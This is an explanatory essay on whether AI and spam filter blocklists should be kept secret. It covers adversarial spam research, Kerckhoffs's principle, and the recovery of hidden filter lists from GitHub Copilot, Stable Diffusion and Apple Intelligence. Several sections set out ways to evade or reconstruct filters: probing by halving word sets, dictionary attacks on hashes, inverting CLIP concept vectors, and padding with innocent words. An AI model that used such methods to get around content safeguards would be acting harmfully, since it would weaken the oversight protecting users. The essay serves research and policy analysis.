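# Keeping AI safety filter patterns secret, and checking a filter that is not published

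## What a lexical filter is and why its patterns may be kept secret

A lexical filter is a program that blocks or flags text that contains listed words, phrases or character patterns. Email providers, forums and wikis use such filters against spam and vandalism. AI developers use them to keep certain text out of a model's training data, or to stop a chatbot from answering certain requests. Many developers keep the exact patterns secret so that users cannot reword text to avoid them. This secrecy also prevents scientists from rerunning the test behind a claim that the filter works.

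Each rule of a filter is a pattern: a word, a phrase, or a regular expression (a formula that describes a set of strings). The full set of patterns is the blocklist. Suppose a theatre wants to stop its website's chatbot from promising free seats. It writes one pattern, `free tickets?`, which matches both "free ticket" and "free tickets" because the question mark makes the "s" optional. If the chatbot writes "You can have free tickets for Saturday", the filter correctly blocks the sentence. If it writes "You can have seats for Saturday at no charge", the filter lets the same promise through. And if it writes "The box office will free tickets that nobody collects by noon", the filter blocks a harmless sentence. Both errors occur even though the program works as written, because it checks for a string of characters and not for a promise.

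A classifier, meaning a trained model that scores text for a category of harm, would probably do better on the last two sentences. Lexical filters stay in use beside classifiers all the same. Vaseva (2019), in *You shall not publish*, studied the rules that check edits to the English Wikipedia and found that they take care of obvious but persistent vandalism, which leaves the volunteers free to judge the less obvious kind. ("Detector" is the common word for lexical filters, classifiers and any other system that decides what to flag.)

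AI developers put filters in four places. A training data filter scans documents before the model is trained on them, and either removes the matches or passes them to a classifier to check again. An input filter checks the user's message before it reaches the model, and an output filter checks the model's answer before the user sees it. A log filter searches past conversations for ones that a human should review.

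The case for secrecy depends on where the filter is applied. A user whose message is blocked usually sees this at once and can try other words. Someone whose conversation turns up in a log search may never find out, and so has nothing to adjust to. Most people who wrote the web pages in a training set weren't thinking about any developer's filter.

### Two error rates

Two numbers describe how well a detector works:

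- catch rate (also called recall) = harmful items flagged ÷ all harmful items
- false positive rate = harmless items flagged ÷ all harmless items

A filter's catch rate is nearly useless without the rate at which it blocks things it shouldn't, since a filter that blocks everything has a perfect catch rate. In *From Third-Party to First-Party* (2026), a paper on web addresses that track visitors, 181 pattern rules caught 5,482 tracking addresses, 63% of those in the test set, where two existing public blocklists had caught none. The rules would also have blocked 260 other addresses, or 3%.

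When harmful messages are rare, a false positive rate of three per cent can make most flags wrong. Suppose a filter with these rates reads 10,000 messages, of which 100 are harmful. It catches 63 of the harmful messages and also flags 297 harmless ones, so more than four in five flags are wrong. Judging how a filter affects ordinary users therefore requires knowing how rare harmful messages are, as well as the two rates.

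A filter's author can make false alarms very rare by writing narrow patterns, but the filter will then miss more of what it should catch. *ICLab* (2019) describes a censorship-measurement platform that uses 308 regular expressions to recognise the notices that censors show in place of a blocked website. The researchers checked by hand that each expression matches only specific known notices, so the expressions miss small variations that any person would recognise as the same page. To find the missed notices, the team needed other methods, such as comparing the underlying structure of pages, which found 15 new kinds of notice in five countries.

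Nobody had complained about those 15, which is typical. Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder gave the general reason in a 1975 paper, which Levchenko (2017) reproduces in *Principles*. A mistake in a list of what to permit blocks something legitimate, and people notice quickly, but a mistake in a list of what to forbid lets something through, which may go unnoticed in normal use. Every blocklist is a list of what to forbid, so somebody has to look for its misses.

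### Five reasons to withhold the patterns

The first reason is to prevent circumvention, which means rewording a request so that the detector misses it but the meaning stays the same. UESPWiki's *Edit Filter*, a policy page of a wiki about video games, argues that if the wiki revealed the words typical of spam that some of its filters look for, spammers would leave those words out until the filters were useless. This argument assumes that people who want to get past the filter would read the list, that they could say the same thing in other words, and, least certain of the three, that they couldn't discover the patterns anyway by trial and error.

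The other four reasons have nothing to do with evasion.

A developer may not want to publish a blocklist of slurs because doing so would spread the slurs. *Abuse filter policy*, for example, lists exposing "potentially harmful or unwanted material" as a reason to hide a filter, separate from preventing circumvention, though it is only a draft by one wiki editor, K6ka. A warning page in front of the list would address most of this concern, and the concern is no reason to refuse a researcher who asks for the list.

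Another reason for secrecy is that a blocklist on biological weapons collects terms that specialists thought important, so a newcomer could use it as a reading list. Unlike the first reason, this one would apply even if the developer had switched the filter off. *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* (Hall, Mundahl and Park, 2025) discusses a broader worry, that disclosing more about how AI systems work makes misuse more likely. It compares this with old arguments over encrypted messaging, where security researchers overwhelmingly supported developing and studying tools that criminals also use, but it grants that the parallel is limited. The parallel looks weak for a list of dangerous terms, because encrypted messaging protects dissidents and journalists, while publishing a list of pathogen vocabulary protects nobody.

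The fourth reason is trade secrecy. Assembling and testing a good list of patterns costs money, and a competitor could copy a published one for nothing. Hall and colleagues note that industry made the same argument against openness in computer security, and that growing openness there does not appear to have seriously harmed the industry. In any case, a confidentiality agreement would satisfy this concern.

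The last reason is avoiding criticism. A published list would show which groups, politicians or events a developer chose to block, and which obvious terms it forgot. No developer is likely to give this as its reason, so the evidence will nearly always be indirect. Outsiders can sometimes observe secrecy that goes further than the stated reason requires. On Wikipedia's edit filter noticeboard (2021), an editor named nine hidden filters that seemed to target everyday vandalism, which many public filters already handled, and added that there were dozens more. Habit would explain this just as well as a wish to avoid criticism, and the editor was judging the filters by their titles, which are a poor basis for deciding whether the secrecy is justified.

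A developer who calls a list confidential "for safety reasons" could mean any of the first three. The difference matters because only preventing circumvention requires hiding the patterns from everyone who might want to get past the filter, and even then the developer could share them with a trusted tester.

### Kerckhoffs's principle and the missing key

Security engineers have an old objection to protecting a system by hiding how it works. In 1883 the Dutch linguist August Kerckhoffs published six rules for military ciphers. The second was that the system must not require secrecy and must cause no trouble if the enemy steals it. *Kerckhoffs' Principle* (Petitcolas, 2023) gives the modern form: the security of a cipher must depend only on the choice of its keys, and designers should treat everything else, including the algorithm, as public knowledge. The mathematician Claude Shannon shortened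 the principle to "the enemy knows the system".

Saltzer and Schroeder applied the rule to computers in general. Protection should rest on keys or passwords, which are easier to guard than a whole design, and never on attackers' ignorance of the design. Reviewers can then examine the design without weakening the protection, and a sceptical user can check it before relying on it. They added that nobody can realistically keep a widely distributed system secret.

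Keeping a system's design secret is usually called "security through obscurity", a term engineers use as criticism. Hall and colleagues accept that hiding a system's workings can make an attacker's job harder. The criticism is of making secrecy the main protection instead of one measure among several, which is risky and breeds false confidence. Saltzer and Schroeder similarly noted in a footnote that some people would keep even a sound design secret, because this makes breaking in harder and, especially, increases the risk of detection. This applies to filters because someone who has to search for gaps will trigger the filter many times, and an operator who reads the logs can notice.

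Defenders of secret lists argue that Kerckhoffs's principle doesn't count against them, because a filter has no key and so cannot be designed to follow it. A 128-bit cryptographic key is one of about 3.4 × 10³⁸ equally likely strings, and if it leaks, the owner can draw another. A cipher's designer can therefore keep only the key secret and publish the rest. But the patterns in a word list have to be the words people actually use for the topic, so they are neither long nor random. After a leak, the theatre cannot replace `free tickets?` with a string of random letters and still catch promises of free tickets. Once the list is published, the filter has no other secret to protect it.

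The same fact also supports the opposite conclusion. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019), which covers defences against inputs built to make a machine learning system err, allows a defender to keep a small secret. The secret should generally be easy to replace, and nobody should be able to extract information about it by querying the system. The paper's example of a bad secret is a fixed random vector added to every output of a network, because anyone who knows what an output should have been can recover the vector by subtraction.

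A word list fails the first condition for the reason just given. When used in an input or output filter, it also fails the second, because each message the filter blocks or lets through reveals a little of the list. Storing the list as hashes, short codes that are easy to compute and hard to reverse, does not stop someone who can guess a word and compute its code. How long a hidden list stays hidden is an empirical question that depends on how many tries people get and how much the system shows them.

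Hall and colleagues acknowledge a difficulty for the case for openness. Many AI systems rely on a measure that stands in for what the developer wants, and people game the measure once they know it. Hall and colleagues know of no good analogue in security research for a system that becomes less useful simply because its details are public. A blocklist is one of these stand-in measures, so keeping it secret can help a developer. But the benefit wears off and takes a lot of work to renew, which makes secrecy a poor basis for a safety claim.

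A developer could measure how much secrecy helps by comparing the filter's catch rate against people who do not know the patterns with its catch rate against people who do. Carlini and colleagues would skip the first measurement because they see no justification for studying an attacker who is unaware of the defence. That is probably too strict for a chatbot filter, since many of the people it stops will never have thought about it. A developer should still plan around the catch rate against people who know the patterns.

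### What a secret list stops a researcher from doing

Suppose a developer reports that its filter catches 90% of harmful requests in some category. An outsider could check this by rerunning the study with the same patterns and test sentences, but only if the patterns are published. This kind of check is called reproducibility. If the patterns are secret, the outsider can still test the claim by writing new sentences, sending them to the live system and counting how many the filter catches, provided there is a live system that responds.

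The response is often hard to interpret. The chatbot's model may refuse a request that the filter didn't catch, so the outsider measures the filter and the model together. If the new test gives 60%, nobody outside can tell whether the original study was flawed, the developer has changed the list since then, or the new sentences were harder. A filter on training data or logs sends no response to anyone, so keeping its list secret blocks both kinds of check in practice, unless the developer helps.

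A claim about a filter can be testable even if the filter's patterns are secret. Carlini and colleagues hold that a scientific claim needs some experiment that could contradict it, and that a claim about a defence therefore needs a threat model, which states assumptions about what the attacker wants, knows and can do. "Our filter blocks harmful content" does not meet this standard, even if the developer publishes every pattern. A developer could meet it while keeping the patterns secret by claiming, for example, "Our filter catches 90% of requests of this kind from users who have not seen the patterns."

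### Steps between full secrecy and full publication

Security researchers are used to disclosing things by degrees. Hall and colleagues describe the common practice with software flaws, in which the finder tells the developer privately first and the public after a delay. A developer with a blocklist has a similar range of choices:

1. **Category names.** Outsiders learn what the filter is for and can point out a missing category. Evaders learn almost nothing.
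2. **The number of patterns.** This is weak information, since a long list can be a bad one. A changed number does at least reveal that the list has changed.
3. **Error rates.** Outsiders now have a claim to test, if the developer publishes both rates and explains how it chose the test items. Until they test it they are taking the developer's word.
4. **Test data.** Outsiders can send the same items through the live system, or try a rival filter on them. This step leaks something. If the developer marks which items the filter flagged, readers know that each of those contains a pattern.
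5. **Access for vetted people.** Wikipedia's edit filter helper policy lets chosen users read the code and logs of hidden filters without being able to change them. Administrators grant and revoke the right, and the policy page counts 23 holders on the English Wikipedia. A vetted person can rerun a study, and everyone else has to trust that person's account of it.
6. **The full list.** Anyone can now rerun the study, if the developer also releases the test data and the program that does the matching. The program matters more than one might think: `free tickets?` misses "Free Tickets" unless the program ignores capital letters.

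## Spam filters: how much protection a hidden word list gives

Email spam is a good test of the claim that a filter stops working once its patterns are public. Spammers have a financial reason to get past filters and can reword a message with little effort, and computer scientists have modeled the contest mathematically since at least 2004.

SpamAssassin, a free filter that many mail servers run, has public rules. Each rule adds or subtracts a stated number of points, and by default the program marks a message as spam when its total reaches five. Gmail, Outlook and other large providers publish advice for senders but not their rules. Comparing how much spam gets through SpamAssassin and through these providers' filters wouldn't show the effect of secrecy alone, because the providers also see far more mail and have more staff to work on filtering.

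SpamAssassin's code is public, but it has an optional component that learns word weights from the mail of the server it runs on, so a spammer who has read all the code still doesn't know those weights. They are about as close as a word filter comes to having a key in Kerckhoffs's sense, since the owner can replace them by retraining the component.

### A sender who knows the filter

Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004), in *Adversarial Classification*, treat spam filtering as a game between a filter's designer and a sender. The filter gives each word a weight:

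weight = log (how often the word occurs in spam ÷ how often it occurs in legitimate mail)

A linear spam filter gives each word a weight and blocks a message if the weights of its words add up to more than a threshold. The simplest kind is a plain blocklist, where any one listed word is enough to block the message. A spammer can alter a message, but every alteration makes it less useful to the spammer, and a message altered too much no longer sells anything.

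In the experiment, the sender knew every weight in the filter and would make up to 20 word changes to get a spam message through. The test messages came from a linguistics mailing list, 481 of them spam and 2,412 legitimate. Without tampering, the filter missed 94 of the spam messages. It missed all 481 when the sender could add innocent words, and 408 when the sender could only swap words for synonyms.

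Secrecy looks less essential once the filter's designer can respond, which the researchers tested next. The new filter estimates, for each message that looks innocent, the probability that it is spam a sender disguised with a practical amount of effort. It missed 93 of the spam messages with added words, one fewer than the old filter had missed with no tampering, and it blocked no legitimate mail. When senders used synonyms instead, it missed 164.

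The synonym figures matter more for AI filters, because circumventing one means changing the words while keeping the meaning. The spam filter caught 80% of spam before anyone tampered with the messages, 15% when the sender knew the filter, and 66% once the designer had planned for that sender. In this experiment, the sender's knowledge lowered the catch rate by 65 percentage points at first, and by 14 points after the designer adapted.

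That recovery assumes the designer knows exactly what the sender can change and how burdensome each change is, which Dalvi and colleagues admit is unlikely in practice. They also ran the word-adding game for many rounds, and it never settled. Senders overused padding words until the filter treated them as suspicious, then dropped them. The filter's weights for those words then drifted back, and the words became useful again. Anyone who publishes a filter can expect to keep revising it. Whether a hidden filter needs less revision depends on how fast senders can learn about it from outside.

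### How many test messages a sender needs

*Adversarial Learning* (Lowd and Meek, 2005) drops the assumption that the sender knows the filter's weights. The sender starts with one message that the filter blocks and one that it lets through, and can send test messages to see which arrive. The sender's aim is to find a message that gets through and differs as little as possible from the one they wanted to send, not to reconstruct the filter.

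A sender can recover an entire plain blocklist with about *n* tests, one for each of *n* candidate words. If the filter reacts only to combinations of *k* words, trying every combination takes on the order of *nᵏ* tests. With 1,024 candidate words there are more than half a million pairs to test, so secrecy protects a list of pairs much better than a list of single words.

Lowd and Meek proved that finding out whether a given word ever makes a difference to a weighted filter is NP-complete, so nobody knows a method that is fast in every case. Yet if every change counts equally, the sender can always find a message that gets through with at most twice the minimum number of changes. The number of tests this takes grows only polynomially with the number of words (like *n²* or *n³* rather than *2ⁿ*). Secrecy therefore protects the weights better than it keeps out spam, and a filter that nobody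 has ever reconstructed may still let spam through every day.

A sender can also uncover a plain word list with fewer than one test per word. Suppose that exactly one of 1,024 words triggers a filter. Sending a message with half of the words shows which half contains the trigger, sending half of the remaining words narrows it to 256, and so on. Ten tests are enough, because 1,024 is 2¹⁰. Finding 200 trigger words hidden among 23,000 dictionary words would take about 15 tests per trigger, or about 3,000 in total. A user who only wants to find the one word that got a 16-word message blocked needs four.

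Disguising spam from a realistic weighted filter takes far more tests. Lowd and Meek trained two such filters on 500,000 messages that Hotmail users had labelled as spam or legitimate, then simulated a sender who tried to disguise a spam message using a list of 23,000 English words. The median run took 261,000 tests against a naive Bayes filter, like the one in the game above, and 119,000 against a maximum entropy filter, which has the same form but sets its weights differently. A sender who tried only the 1,000 most common words needed about 25,000 tests against the first and 10,000 against the second. More than half the time, the disguise was within 17% of the smallest possible change to the message.

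Those medians exclude the runs in which the sender never found a single word that changed the filter's decision, which were 16% of runs against the first filter and 28% against the second. But Lowd and Meek designed their method to be easy to analyse, not to minimise tests, and they expected that a sender with some knowledge of the field could use significantly fewer. The counts are a poor guide to how long a real filter would withstand probing. They do show that a blocklist of single words, the form many lexical filters take, is close to the easiest kind of filter to probe.

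### Limits, delays and silent flags

Secrecy works best against an attacker who gets only one try. In *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security* (2004), the law professor Peter Swire argues that a hidden trap may stop the first assault on a military base, but that hiding a defence is much less useful against people who can probe it repeatedly with little effort and learn from each attempt, as they can in much of computer security. A provider can make it harder for attackers to learn about its filter by limiting, delaying or withholding the results of their attempts.

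In *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, Lowd and Meek again used Hotmail data to measure how much the filter's answers help a sender. They counted how many innocent-looking words a sender must add to get half of the currently blocked spam through.

| What the sender does | Words added, naive Bayes filter | Words added, maximum entropy filter |
|---|---|---|
| Guesses from public text, no tests | 112 | 149 |
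| Tests until it has enough useful words | 59 (3,083 tests) | 20 (4,262 tests) |
| Tests until it has the best words | 29 (61,982 tests) | 9 (68,987 tests) |

A sender who got no feedback needed about four times as much padding to get past one filter and about 17 times as much to get past the other. But that sender could still get half of the blocked spam through by adding 150 words or fewer, so even perfect secrecy left these filters easy to evade.

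Whether a limit on tests deters people depends on what they stand to gain. Lowd and Meek consider 100,000 test emails reasonable for getting 10 million messages through, but say 10,000 may be too many if the filter guards only 1,000 accounts. For a chatbot with a plain blocklist, the limit would have to be very tight. Closing an account after three blocked messages would stop most people before they got the ten answers in the example above, but not someone with several accounts.

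Such a limit would hinder research more than evasion. Checking a claimed catch rate of 90% to within three percentage points takes about 400 test messages, by the usual margin-of-error formula for surveys, while getting one request past the filter may take only four.

Delay gives limited protection, because a sender can write all ten test messages in advance, send them together and wait only once. Lowd and Meek note that most of the testing in their attacks can also run in parallel. Delay becomes useful if the provider changes the filter while the sender waits. In their experiment, padding got more than 99% of previously blocked spam past the maximum entropy filter. After they retrained the filter on mail that included padded spam, it blocked about as much as it had originally. They call frequent retraining the only remedy they found effective, but describe the experiment as preliminary.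 The test was also fairly easy, because the padding in the training and test mail came from the same word lists.

Making the filter give some wrong answers on purpose does little to protect the word list. A sender can repeat each test and average the results, and the filter makes more mistakes on everyone else's mail.

Hiding the filter's decisions from senders should work best, because a sender who never learns which messages were flagged can't do any of this testing. Email providers can't hide them completely, though. In these studies, the sender opens an account behind the filter and checks the inbox. 150sec, a technology news site, describes another way senders learned that a message had arrived. When someone opened it, the email program fetched a tiny image from the sender's server.

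An AI developer that searches its chat logs is better placed to keep its word list secret, since users may never find out that a message was flagged. If the developer later warns or bans a user, the user learns that something was flagged, but only after a delay and without finding out which message caused it. Searching logs silently is a kind of surveillance, which Swire, in a comment on a blog post by Shostack (2004), singled out as the one clear area where everything depends on keeping methods secret.

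### How hiding a rule can hurt the party that hides it

Secrecy has so far seemed to help the filter's owner, either a little or a lot, but it can also make the owner's decisions worse.

Suppose a bank wants to lend to everyone whose true credit score is at least 50, and any applicant can easily raise their score on paper by up to 10 points without becoming a safer borrower. If the bank publishes its rule, it should require a score of 60. Applicants with true scores of 50 or more can then reach 60 and get the loan, those below 50 can't, and the bank makes no mistakes.

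Now suppose the bank hides the bar and the applicants guess that it is 57. An applicant at 52 goes up to 57 and stops. An applicant at 58 sees no reason to do anything. The bank refuses both of them, along with every other good applicant between 50 and 60. The guess was wrong by three points, and the bank is now wrong about a band ten points wide. (If applicants guess 63 instead, only those between 50 and 53 lose out, because they think the bar is beyond their reach and don't try.)

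Ghalme, Nair and colleagues (2021), in *Strategic Classification in the Dark*, worked out the general version. They define the price of opacity as a difference between two error rates:

price of opacity = error rate when people must guess the rule − error rate when they know it

A positive price means the bank would make fewer mistakes by publishing its rule. *Bayesian Strategic Classification* (2024) credits Ghalme and colleagues with first showing that the price can be positive for rules that people adapt to. They also found cases where it is negative, so hiding the rule sometimes reduces mistakes.

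They prove that hiding the bank's rule must increase mistakes if it changes the outcome for a share of applicants more than twice the published rule's error rate. Each changed outcome either corrects a mistake or creates one, and hiding can't correct more mistakes than the published rule made. Above that threshold, corrections therefore make up less than half of the changes, and the rest are new mistakes.

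A test on real data used 20,222 loan records from Prosper, a website where people lend to one another. Each simulated applicant saw a number of past applications and the decisions on them, guessed the rule, and adjusted their own application to fit. When applicants saw few examples, hiding the rule raised the error rate by about nine percentage points, and the hidden rule wrongly refused roughly half of the qualified applicants whom the published rule would have approved. When each applicant saw 4,096 examples, hiding the rule still raised the error rate by about four points.

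The applicants were simulated, and the bank set its bar as if everyone could see it. Ghalme and colleagues chose this deliberately because nearly all the methods a company could use for such a problem assume a public rule. They show that a bank could also learn a suitable rule for applicants who have to guess the bar, if it knew how they would guess. But hiding the rule usually leaves the bank without that knowledge.

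The loss comes from good applicants who try to meet the rule and miss, so it carries over to a blocklist only if legitimate users change their messages to get past the filter. In the spam game of Dalvi and colleagues, legitimate senders never change their messages, so the loss can't occur. Real newsletter senders do, and with SpamAssassin they can check a draft before sending it. A nurse would probably also rephrase a question about overdoses that a chatbot had blocked, if she knew which word was the problem.

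The other half of the bank example applies less well to blocklists. The bank set its threshold high enough that bad applicants couldn't meet it even when they knew what it was. Most blocklists have no such margin, because a person who knows the list can often avoid it by changing one word. The drawbacks of opacity are a good reason to tell blocked users more about what went wrong, but not, on their own, to publish a list of terms about biological weapons.

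### When publishing helps the defenders more

Swire's model compares how much disclosure helps attackers with how much it helps defenders. If it helps defenders a lot and attackers little, it is better to publish, as open-source programmers do. In the opposite case, it is better to keep the secret, as armies do. If disclosure helps both a lot, the choice depends on which effect is larger, and if it helps neither, secrecy hardly matters.

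According to Swire, disclosure helps defenders most when many third parties use the system, when the friendly ones can't be told without also telling attackers, and when no central authority can order everyone to improve their defences. SpamAssassin fits this description because it runs on many independent servers with no one in charge of them all. A chatbot company differs because it runs one filter, can change it overnight, and knows which outsiders it trusts. These differences count against publishing the list to the world, but they make it fairly easy to share the list with a few chosen testers.

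*Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* found that disclosing a software flaw in full, rather than in a limited way, made attacks spread faster and to more targets. Disclosure may harm a blocklist more than it harms software, because a company can repair a software flaw for good, while a new pattern blocks only one wording.

Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2026) prove in *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment*, under cryptographic assumptions, that there are language models for which some harmful prompts escape every input filter that runs much faster than the model. For these prompts, it makes no difference whether the filter is published or kept secret.

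*Strategic Games and Algorithmic Secrecy* (2019), by the legal scholars Ignacio Cofone and Katherine Strandburg, argues that people invoke the fear of gaming far too readily, and proposes a narrower test. The risk of gaming justifies secrecy only if disclosure would tell people something they could act on, they could change what the rule measures without too much trouble, and that change would not affect the thing the rule is meant to detect. A list of words in an input filter usually meets all three conditions, since a user can swap a word and still ask for the same thing. A rule that flags any account sending more than 10,000 emails an hour fails the test because a spammer who reads it can comply only by sending less spam, so the provider has no reason to hide it.

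## Lists shipped in hashed or encrypted form: GitHub Copilot, Stable Diffusion and Apple Intelligence

An email provider can count a sender's test messages and close the account when there are too many. A company that installs its filter on the customer's computer can't limit testing this way, because the customer can run the filter as often as they like without contacting the company. The list the filter relies on also has to be on that computer. GitHub, Apple and the developers of the image generator Stable Diffusion each shipped such a list in hashed or encrypted form, and each time outsiders worked out what it contained.

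### Copilot's banned words

GitHub Copilot is an AI assistant that suggests code while a programmer types. In 2021 Brendan Dolan-Gavitt, a computer scientist at New York University (NYU), found a list of 1,170 hashed words inside it. Copilot did not respond to text containing a listed word or suggest text containing one. According to *Banned*, an NYU article about the research, the list covered offensive terms but also "Israel", "Palestine", "communist", "liberal" and "socialist".

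A program can check text against a list of hashes without storing the words themselves. It hashes each word in the text and looks for the result in the list. Someone who opens the file sees 1,170 codes that look like random numbers. They can tell how long the list is and, by comparing two versions, roughly how much of it changed, but they can't read the words on it.

Dolan-Gavitt described the method as "really just a list of bad words", and thought that some entries looked intended more to avoid embarrassment than to protect anyone from offensive text. This is one expert's reading, though the entries fit it. The word "socialist" offends hardly anyone, but a programming tool that volunteers an opinion on socialism could embarrass GitHub. A more charitable explanation is that a word list can't tell a reasonable remark about Palestine from a vile one, and blocking both may have seemed a small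 loss in a tool for writing code. People outside GitHub couldn't ask why these words were blocked until someone had read the list.

GitHub's current documentation page *inline suggestions* defines content filtering in general terms, as scanning prompts and responses to block "harmful, offensive, or insecure content". Users could not tell from this definition that the word "liberal" had been on the list.

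### Why hashing a word hides so little

Hashes don't protect a word that someone can guess, and a person can try every English word by hashing a whole dictionary and seeing which results match the list. This is a dictionary attack, and people have long used it to recover bad passwords. The time it takes depends on how many inputs are possible:

time = number of possible inputs ÷ hashes per second

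A computer that calculates a billion hashes a second can hash every word in a 500,000-word dictionary in half a millisecond, and all 250 billion two-word phrases in about four minutes. All three-word phrases would take about four years, but nearly all of those are nonsense, and the ones made from the 20,000 most common words take a little over two hours. Trying every 128-bit cryptographic key at the same speed would take about 10²² years.

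Passwords are often guessable too, and websites that store them as hashes have two standard defences, but neither helps a word filter much. The first is to mix a different random string, called a salt, into each entry, so that an attacker has to go through the dictionary again for every entry. For Copilot's 1,170 words, this would raise the time from half a millisecond to about 0.6 seconds. The second is to use a deliberately slow hash function. If each hash took a millisecond, recovering the salted list would take about a week, but the filter would have to compute 1,170 hashes for each word it checked, which would take more than a second. Slow hashing is practical for a login page because it checks one password at a time, but a filter has to check everything the user types.

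Hashing is much more useful for a whole list than for single entries. Nobody can guess the whole list at once, and outsiders can use a published hash of it to detect later changes.

### Stable Diffusion's hidden concepts

In August 2022, Stability AI released Stable Diffusion, a model that generates images from text descriptions, with a safety filter that blacks out explicit images. The filter's code was public but undocumented, and nobody could read the list of things it looked for. In *Red-Teaming the Stable Diffusion Safety Filter*, Rando, Paleka and colleagues (2022) worked out how the filter operated and then recovered most of the list.

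The filter relies on CLIP, an OpenAI model that converts both images and text into vectors, in this case lists of 768 numbers. OpenAI trained CLIP so that an image and a caption that fits it get vectors pointing in similar directions. The filter measures how similar two directions are with a standard formula, in which **a** is the vector of the image and **b** the vector of a forbidden concept:

similarity = (**a** · **b**) ÷ (|**a**| × |**b**|)

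The result is 1 if the two vectors point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. The filter compares every image with 17 concepts, each with its own threshold between 0.18 and 0.22, and blacks out the image if any similarity is above its threshold. The threshold for "nude", for example, is 0.19, so an image that scores 0.20 on that concept is blacked out.

Three more concepts, which the researchers call "special care concepts", all describe children. When an image is close to one of them, the filter lowers the thresholds for the 17 main concepts, so it blocks some images that would otherwise have narrowly passed. Being close to a special care concept isn't enough on its own to get an image blocked.

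The developers shipped these 20 concepts only as vectors. Rando and colleagues compare the vectors to hashes, but CLIP makes a poor hash function. A proper hash function doesn't reveal whether a wrong guess is close, whereas CLIP gives related phrases similar vectors, so a wrong guess can still show that the right one is near. Running a list of common and offensive words through CLIP took about a minute on a graphics card that anyone can rent for less than a dollar. The researchers recovered 15 of the 17 main concepts exactly, and two of the three special care concepts.

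After Rando and colleagues released the paper, someone told them that the plain list was already online in a repository belonging to LAION, a group that publishes open datasets for training AI. Nothing linked that repository to Stable Diffusion, and the developers hadn't mentioned it when people asked them directly what the hidden concepts were. The LAION list confirmed the exact matches and supplied the three missing entries. For one of these, the researchers had guessed "naked person", which scored 0.93 against the hidden vector, but the real entry specified a child, so a guess can score very high and still miss the most important part of an entry. The LAION list also had five special care concepts where Stable Diffusion used three, and the researchers could not find out why.

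All 17 main concepts concerned nudity or sex, and none concerned violence or gore. The researchers had already suspected this gap because the filter blocked none of the violent images they generated, but testing alone could not have confirmed it. If 100 violent images all get through, the usual statistical rule still allows for a filter that blocks up to about 3% of them, and the result doesn't show whether the developers tried to cover violence and did it badly or never tried. The list resolved that question. It also explained why violent images of children got through, since the special care concepts only make the filter stricter about sexual content.

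People who built apps on Stable Diffusion needed to know that its "safety filter" did not cover gore. Someone making a drawing app for children might reasonably have assumed from the name that it did, and so not have added a filter of their own.

When Rando and colleagues shared their findings, the developers acknowledged that the filter was far from perfect. They said they had disguised the concepts to minimise users' exposure to explicit content. The researchers considered this valid but thought the drawbacks outweighed it. App builders had been unable to judge the risks or add stronger protection where they needed it, and a developer could use the same technique to hide political censorship.

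The researchers have the stronger argument. The list has only 20 words and short phrases, and a warning above it would have been enough. Even if the developers had kept the list hidden, they could have written in the documentation, "This filter checks for sexual content only." That sentence isn't explicit, and app builders would have gotten most of the information they needed from it.

The developers did not say they hid the concepts to prevent circumvention, which would have been an even weaker reason. Someone who runs Stable Diffusion on their own computer can turn the filter off, so hiding the concepts does little to stop someone determined to make explicit images. Secrecy mainly affects people who want to rely on the filter.

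Reviewers also had little time to examine the filter. Stability AI released the model to everyone 12 days after announcing a controlled release for researchers. The developers added the filter only three days before the public release, so researchers with early access had a model without it for most of that period.

### Apple's encrypted rules

Apple Intelligence is a set of AI features for Apple's phones, tablets and computers, including suggested email replies and image generation. Some of its models run on the device, and Apple shipped encrypted files of safety rules with them. In 2025 a developer decrypted and published the files, which contained phrases and regular expressions.

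Ordinary hashing doesn't work for rules like these. The hashes of "ticket" and "tickets" are unrelated, so a hashed list can match only exact strings, and a program must be able to read a pattern such as `free tickets?` to apply it. A device can decrypt encrypted rules when it applies them, but it must then have access to the key, and the device belongs to the customer. Encryption that protects a file well in transit between two people who trust each other is therefore much weaker at keeping the rules secret from that customer.

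The same applies to most of what a company installs on its customers' devices. In *Harvesting Apple's Orchard*, Agyemang and Asante (2026) collected 1,137 machine learning model files from Apple's system software and from devices, including models for spam filtering. They converted 155 previously opaque bundles into a form that other programs can load. Unlike a decrypted word list, a trained classifier is mostly numbers, so even after conversion a person can't tell what it will block by reading it.

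Apple's safety categories had become public earlier. In the blog post *6th August 2024*, Willison (2024) quoted instructions that Apple had written for its own models. In one of them, Apple told a model to label image requests as safe or unsafe, and listed 12 unsafe categories, including gore, violence, weapons and self-harm. The categories showed that Apple, unlike the developers of Stable Diffusion, had at least meant to cover violence, but they didn't show which words Apple had chosen to block.

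The best available accounts of the decrypted rules come from people who browsed them and posted what they noticed, so they are only examples. In *Decrypted Apple Intelligence safety filters*, a discussion on the forum Tildes, one reader reported that the American rules for suggested email replies banned "black americans", "white people" and "illegal immigrant", and that the Danish rules banned the same phrases in Danish. The reader had expected a Danish list to include words sensitive in Denmark, and concluded that Apple was trying to avoid attention from the American media.

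That conclusion goes further than the evidence. A company that needs rules in many languages may translate its first list and improve the translations later, and two lists aren't enough to tell which explanation is right. The observation is more useful as a check on Apple's own description of its safeguards. Apple's technical report, *Apple Intelligence Foundation Language Models* (2025), lists "locale-specific evaluation" among them. Apple may well have tested the Danish version separately, but if the reader is right, the tests had not led it to write a Danish list. An outsider could hardly have discovered this by testing, because a suggested reply that never appears leaves nothing to compare.

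Other readers noticed that one set of rules combined many entries about death with corrections to the capitalisation of Apple's brand names. A common slang substitute for "kill" seemed to be missing. Another person on Tildes suggested looking for insults that Apple had left out, to see which groups it had not bothered to protect, and pointed out that other developers could copy the rules to make their own systems harder to use for racism and sexism. A company that considers its list a trade secret would object to this, but the other developers' users would benefit.

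Apple had earlier used an undisclosed word list to filter text that customers wanted engraved on its products. Citizen Lab's *Engrave Danger* (2021) identified 1,105 keyword rules in that filter.

In *Model Guardrails Too Restrictive?*, a thread on Apple's own forum, Apple staff replied to developers about false alarms but didn't mention the decrypted rules. They apologised for "all the headaches", asked developers to send in harmless prompts that the system had blocked, and described a setting that relaxes the guardrails, Apple's name for these checks, for tasks such as summarising the news. They also confirmed that the guardrails depend on the user's language and region.

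### Tracing a false alarm to its cause

A readable list also helps people whose harmless requests are blocked. Rando and colleagues asked Stable Diffusion for a photograph of Donald Trump jumping into a pool in a swimsuit, and the filter blocked 8 of 15 attempts, although the images weren't explicit. When they replaced his name with "Joe Biden", "Penelope Cruz", "a man" or "a woman", it blocked none.

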